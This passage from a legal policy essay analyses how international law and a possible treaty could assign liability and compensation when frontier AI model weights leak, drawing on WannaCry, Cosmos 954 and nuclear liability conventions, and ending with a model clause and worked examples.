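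The facts were difficult too. Fortune (2017) reported that US officials defended the government's handling of software flaws without confirming the NSA's link to WannaCry. The United States could also argue that victims should have installed Microsoft's patch. However, The Cipher Brief notes that NotPetya also spread by other means, so the patch alone would not have protected everyone. That helps the victims answer a charge of carelessness, but makes it harder to trace all the damage to EternalBlue.

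Alliance politics probably explains much of the British and Japanese governments' silence. In December 2017, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and Canada joined the United States in accusing North Korea of WannaCry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A claim against the United States would have divided that group and threatened intelligence cooperation that those governments valued more than compensation.

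But this does not explain why China and Russia stayed silent. The same entry lists PetroChina and Russia's Sberbank among WannaCry's suspected victims, and both governments are usually willing to criticise the United States. They more likely stayed silent because both have hacking tools of their own. If the United States had to pay when criminals used its lost exploit, China and Russia would have to pay when someone stole theirs. Russia was also poorly placed to bring a claim over NotPetya, since several governments blamed its military for the attack.

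Governments did not publish their reasons, so nobody can be sure how much each one mattered. The United States had also not accepted the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, which left a claimant with no obvious court. Victims had little chance in American courts either. According to Schneier (2017), lawyers thought it would be nearly impossible for victims to sue the NSA.

This silence is fairly weak evidence that states do not recognise a duty to secure dangerous software, though State A would cite it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to derive a rule from states' failure to prosecute, because that failure did not show that they felt legally bound not to. Governments also brought no claim over Chernobyl, but they quickly agreed that such accidents required a warning. Still, State B's case is harder to make because it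 cannot point to past successful claims.

States may respond differently to leaked weights. Many governments have hacking tools, but only a few have frontier labs, so most states could support a duty to secure weights without taking on much of a burden themselves. In *Duties Owed*, Walton (2017) proposes liability for cross-border cyber harm even without a wrongful act, and argues that its emphasis on redress would appeal to states. An ally might find it easier to request payment on that basis than to accuse State A of breaking the law, although governments have rarely accepted such liability.

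The first claimant may therefore be a country with no frontier lab, few cyber operations and little dependence on intelligence from the home state, because it would risk little by establishing the rule. But such a country would probably also have the least power to make the United States or China pay, so it might gain more by joining other states in requesting an advisory opinion than by claiming alone.

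## Writing the rule into a treaty

A treaty could settle in advance most of the questions that State B would otherwise have to argue by analogy. But it would bind only the states that joined it, so its drafters would need terms that the home states of leading labs might accept.

| What customary law leaves uncertain | What a treaty could provide |
|---|---|
| Whether the prevention duty covers weights | An express duty to secure covered weights |
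| How much security is enough | A minimum level in an annex that the parties can update |
| Whether victims recover after a theft that nobody could stop | Liability without a breach |
| Who must prove what an open model would have made possible | A rule on the burden of proof |
| How soon the home state must warn others | A deadline in hours |
| Whether any court can hear the claim | A claims commission that either side can use |

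### Existing AI treaties and drafts

The Council of Europe's convention on AI would be poorly suited to these terms. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the convention's exemptions for most private-sector activities and for national security uses to limit its effectiveness. These exemptions matter here because private labs hold most frontier weights and governments hold some for national security.

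Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed in light of technology leaders' warnings. But the published draft treaties would mainly control what labs build. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, an American research institute, is meant to stop anyone from building an AI that could destroy humanity. Another draft, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, adds protection for whistleblowers.

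*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would "mandate complementary audits of models, information security and governance practices" for developers above a threshold of computing power. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The audits would help prevent leaks, but State B would still need separate terms on compensation.

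### A fixed security level or a general duty

The simplest clause would require a particular security level, such as RAND's SL4, for all covered weights. State B could then prove a breach by showing that State A had not imposed or enforced SL4, without calling experts on what a reasonable government would have done. A general duty to take appropriate measures would cover threats that nobody had foreseen, but it would bring back the argument over how much care was enough.

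A fixed level also becomes outdated quickly, so the drafters could put the general duty in the treaty and the required levels in an annex. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

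Another version of the MIRI draft has a faster procedure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the head of a new agency change certain technical limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a 15-member council approves it.

The draft uses this procedure for limits on computing power and research. It would also suit security measures that a lab can adopt within days, such as deleting spare copies of its weights. New buildings or chips take years, so the annex would have to list those requirements well before they take effect. The annex should also stop covering a model once anyone can download an equally capable one.

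Meeting the annex should count strongly in State A's favour, but it should not excuse ignoring a specific warning.

### Cosmos 954 and liability without a breach

Even a strict security clause would leave State B without a remedy if State C's spies defeated every required precaution. Liability without a breach would cover that case. Walton explains that the activity must have caused harm that is severe enough, but the causal link does not have to be physical. A treaty on this basis would avoid the "physical consequences" requirement in the Prevention Articles.

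The main model is the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*. Under it, a state is liable without fault for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but if its satellite damages another state's satellite in space, it is liable only if it was at fault. A weights treaty could make a similar distinction. A state would be liable for harm to hospitals and the public even if it had breached no obligation, but liable for the commercial losses of rival AI companies only if it was at fault.

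The convention reduces compensation only if the claimant's side caused damage intentionally or through gross negligence. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, ordinary negligence can be enough to reduce it. With a clause like the convention's, State B might therefore still receive full compensation if its health ministry forgot to pass on a warning.

The convention also allows for more than one launching state, since the term covers both a state that launches an object or procures its launch and a state whose territory or facility is used. When states launch an object jointly, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can divide the cost afterwards. A similar rule for model weights would help State B if a lab had its headquarters in one country and its data centre in another.

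According to LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, these rules had been applied only once by 2005, after the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 crashed. In its statement of claim, published with the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that the Soviet government gave no warning and was slow to answer urgent questions about the reactor. The Soviet ambassador had said there should be no sizeable hazard, but some fragments proved lethally radioactive.

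The search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million, of which it claimed C$6,041,174.70. The claim is dated 23 January 1979, one day before the convention's normal one-year time limit expired. Canada settled for C$3 million, just over a fifth of what it had spent, and the settlement does not mention the convention. It came more than three years after the crash, even though the Soviet Union had acknowledged that the debris was its own.

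Liability without a breach gave Canada a strong bargaining position, but it did not produce full or quick payment. It also left a dispute over what counts as damage. The convention covers death, injury, other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, but no tribunal ruled on that argument. State E would find it harder to fit emergency software repairs into that definition, so a weights treaty should list reasonable preventive costs as damage.

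The drafters should also specify whether the treaty replaces claims under customary law. Canada based its claim on both the convention and general international law, under which it alleged a violation of its sovereignty. *After the Fall*, an analysis of the Canadian claim, argues that the convention ruled out the claims under general law.

### Making the lab pay first

Governments chose a different arrangement for civil nuclear power, in which the reactor's operator pays before the state does. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims do not have to prove that the operator was at fault. They bring their claims against the operator even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Lawyers call this *channelling*, and it means victims need not work out which company made the mistake.

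*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes three layers of funding in the Paris system, totalling €1.5 billion: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. The Vienna Convention gives each state more freedom to set its own limits.

The nuclear rules suit the theft of weights fairly well, because a terrorist attack does not excuse the operator. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson for AI companies from the rule that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. The conventions do excuse operators for damage directly due to armed conflict, so a weights treaty should make clear that peacetime espionage is not an excuse.

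The international conventions have rarely been tested. The Soviet Union was not a party to either at the time of Chernobyl, nor was Japan at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011. Until the late 1980s the two conventions operated separately, so an accident in a country that had joined the Paris Convention did not automatically create liability to victims in a country that had joined the Vienna Convention.

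The American law behind much of this thinking, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, has been used more in practice. It required operators to buy private insurance, which it backed with federal money. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

Tran doubts that channelling would transfer easily to AI, because many companies may adapt and deploy one model, and the smaller ones could not bear the cost. This is a serious problem for AI harms in general but much less so for leaks, because the lab that lost the weights can usually be identified, controlled their security, and has far more money than a typical start-up.

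When governments drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria raised a different objection: channelling put efficiency ahead of justice, because a negligent supplier could escape responsibility. A weights treaty could address this by having the lab pay victims first and then letting it recover the money from a party such as a cloud provider whose mistake let the thief in.

### The Commission's 2006 principles

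The International Law Commission recommended a general version of this arrangement in its 2006 principles on the allocation of loss from hazardous activities. It said states should make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to carry insurance or other financial security, and find additional money if that is not enough. State B could not base a claim on the principles, because they are not binding and share the Prevention Articles' focus on physical consequences, but they are more useful to someone drafting a treaty.

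Pemmaraju recounts how the Commission struggled to divide responsibility between the state and the operator. Julio Barbosa, its special rapporteur from 1985 to 1996, first proposed strict liability for the state. Critics objected that the activities were lawful. Barbosa then proposed that the operator pay even if it was not at fault, and that the state be liable if it had failed to use due diligence.

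This later proposal is probably the best basis for a weights treaty. It would compensate victims even when nobody could have stopped the theft, but would still separately penalize a government that neglected its duties.

The 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India happened at a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Afterwards, developing countries also worried that they would be held responsible for dangers that a foreign company managed and they could not assess. A small country that hosts a foreign lab's data centre could fairly make the same complaint. The treaty could assign the financial backstop to the state where the lab has its headquarters, and leave the host responsible only for its own negligence.

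### Caps and pooled compensation

Full compensation is fairer to victims, but a company cannot buy unlimited insurance. A cap on liability makes the risk easier to insure but, as Kierans and colleagues point out, does not limit the actual harm. Victims bear any loss above the cap. A leak as damaging as NotPetya could exhaust even a fund as large as the Paris system's.

*International Liability for Damage*, a proposal on commercial space activity, suggests a compromise in which governments insure a company's liability above a fixed sum, while states keep unlimited liability for their own actions. Under a similar treaty on model weights, a lab that had taken every precaution would pay up to the fixed sum, but a government that had ignored a specific warning would pay for all the resulting damage.

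Compensation could also come from an international pool. Tran considers this option for cross-border AI harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to attribute, and draws on the no-fault schemes for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines. Those schemes could compensate people without proof of negligence, including in countries with weak courts or insurance markets. Tran expects AI to need a combination of strict liability, pooled compensation, channelling of liability and international risk-sharing, but deliberately does not propose a specific institution.

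For leaks, a pool would be most useful when claims exceeded the cap or when investigators could not tell which lab a heavily modified model had come from. Tran warns that public money could leave companies with the profits and taxpayers with the losses, and would give companies less reason to be careful. The labs could finance the pool themselves. Companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea already contribute to international funds that compensate victims of spills when the shipowner's limited liability does not cover the damage. Labs with better security could pay a lower levy.

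### Deadlines and the temptation to stay silent

The Space Liability Convention has no deadline for warning the states in danger. A weights treaty could require the home state to give a first notice within 72 hours of learning about a leak. The notice could be preliminary, as under the 1986 nuclear notification convention.

However, liability without a breach may discourage labs from reporting leaks, because even a careful lab would have to pay if someone traced an attack to its model. The treaty could remove the cap for any lab that conceals a leak, but a simple calculation shows that this would have a limited effect.

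Suppose that the cap is $1 billion and the lab expects the leak to cause $3 billion of damage whether or not it reports it. If it reports the leak, it pays $1 billion. If it stays silent and there is a probability *p* that someone discovers the truth, its expected cost is:

*p* × $3 billion

Staying silent is cheaper for the lab if *p* is below one third. If the damage is less than $1 billion, removing the cap does not increase what the lab owes.

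The treaty therefore needs other incentives, such as fines for concealment, protection for whistleblowers and insurance that pays only if the lab reports promptly. It should also state that a report is not an admission of fault. Prompt reports would reduce the damage in many cases, so the lab's insurer has its own reason to insist on them.

### Inspection without another leak

Inspection can expose a lab's defences, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests a way to limit that risk. Under its draft, inspectors' access to a developer's data would be logged and supervised, and they might review the data in person at the secure training facility instead of taking it away. Inspectors checking the security of model weights could work the same way and report only a pass or a fail.

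Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. But there is less work on checking a lab's defences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification and covers rules on models, data and code, but not necessarily companies' general cybersecurity. The parties to a treaty would probably have to develop cybersecurity checks themselves.

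Routine visits would matter more than inspections on suspicion. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes letting a majority of the council approve a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to accuse each other, and annual visits would not require them to.

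### A commission that neither side can block

The Space Liability Convention has a good procedure for setting up a tribunal. If negotiations do not settle the claim within a year, either state can require a three-member Claims Commission. If the states cannot agree on a chair, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If one state refuses to appoint its member, the chair can decide the case alone at the other state's request.

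The weakness is that the commission's award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound by it. Canada declared that it would treat awards as binding towards any state that accepted the same obligation (United Nations Treaty Series, 1976). The Soviet Union had made no such declaration, so a commission could only have recommended payment for Cosmos 954.

A weights treaty should make awards binding from the start. If that would keep important states out, the treaty could make awards binding up to a fixed amount and treat anything above it as a recommendation. Reciprocal declarations like Canada's are a weaker alternative, because they would protect the most willing states but may not bind the largest home states.

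### Persuading the leading states to join

The United States and China have the most to lose from such a treaty, and neither is likely to accept open-ended liability. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, a government that agrees to restrain its labs may still refuse to compensate foreign hospitals harmed by a leak.

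A cap would make liability easier to accept, and in return the treaty could offer these states a promise by all parties not to steal each other's covered weights. It is currently uncertain whether such theft is unlawful, and the promise would settle that question between them. Intelligence agencies would dislike the promise, and compliance would be hard to verify, but states with valuable models would benefit directly.

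The treaty could also replace customary claims between its members. Home states would then know the limit of their liability for a leak that was not their fault. Injured states would lose the chance of a larger award under customary law, but that loss is fairly small because a customary claim would probably fail if the home state had been careful.

If governments would not accept even this, they could limit the main treaty to security and notification and put liability in an optional protocol. States that joined only the main treaty would still have a clear duty to protect weights, and they would be responsible under general international law for breaching it.

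### A model clause

The following text is an illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it, and the figures would need negotiation.

> 1. Each party shall require every holder of covered weights in its jurisdiction to meet the security annex, shall inspect each holder annually, and shall act promptly on specific warnings.
> 2. A party that learns of a leak shall notify the treaty secretariat and all parties at risk within 72 hours.
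> 3. The holder shall pay, without proof of fault, for death, injury, damage to property or data, and reasonable preventive costs that a leak causes in another party. Its liability is limited to $1 billion per leak, unless it conceals the leak.
> 4. The home state shall pay any part of that sum still unpaid six months after an award.
> 5. A home state that breaches paragraph 1 or 2 shall pay in full for the resulting damage, less any compensation already paid for it.
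> 6. Once a claimant proves that attackers used leaked weights, the respondent shall prove which losses would have occurred without the leak.
> 7. Publication of weights that have passed the annex's safety tests is not a leak.
> 8. If negotiations do not settle a claim within six months, either side may refer it to the claims commission, whose award is binding.
> 9. Between parties, these paragraphs replace customary claims over the same events.

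### The hospital attacks under the model clause

Suppose the lab and State A met every requirement, but State C stole the weights and the gang used them against State B's hospitals. State B would probably recover nothing from State A under customary law, but under paragraph 3 it can claim from the lab without showing that anyone in State A was careless.

State B still has to prove that the gang used the leaked weights. The lab must then prove which losses would have occurred anyway. Using the earlier figures, State B lost $900 million over 18 months, and an equivalent open model appeared at the end of month 6:

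| What the lab can prove | Award to State B |
|---|---|
| When the open model would have appeared, and that 60% of the earlier loss did not depend on the stolen model | $120 million |
| Only when the open model would have appeared | $300 million |
| Neither | $900 million |

Paragraph 6 therefore matters as much as the cap. Labs and insurers would object that they know little about what happened inside a foreign hospital. A fair compromise might require the lab to prove when the open model was released and State B to prove which attacks needed the stolen model.

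If the award is $120 million and the lab goes bankrupt after its insurer has paid $100 million, State A pays the remaining $20 million. State E can claim the $10 million cost of its emergency repairs without waiting for an attack. It receives the full amount, or $2.2 million if the lab proves that State E would soon have had to make the same repairs.

The result changes if State A learned of the theft on day 3 but warned nobody until day 40. The deadline expired on day 6, so State A breached paragraph 2. Suppose a timely warning would have prevented $50 million of State B's $120 million loss. If the lab has already paid the whole $120 million, State B cannot collect the $50 million again.

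The breach makes a difference when claims exceed the cap. If victims in all countries prove losses totaling $2 billion, the lab's $1 billion covers half of each loss, and State B receives $60 million. Half of the $50 million is still unpaid, so State A owes State B another $25 million, for a total of $85 million.

If an employee posts the weights, the lab is liable in the same way as after a theft. The lab is also liable if it publishes the weights before the model has passed the required tests, and State A must pay in full for any damage caused by its failure to enforce those tests. But if the model passed and the tests missed the danger, State B has no claim over the release under paragraphs 7 and 9. The parties would have to decide whether to leave such damage uncompensated to protect open research, or cover it from a pooled fund.
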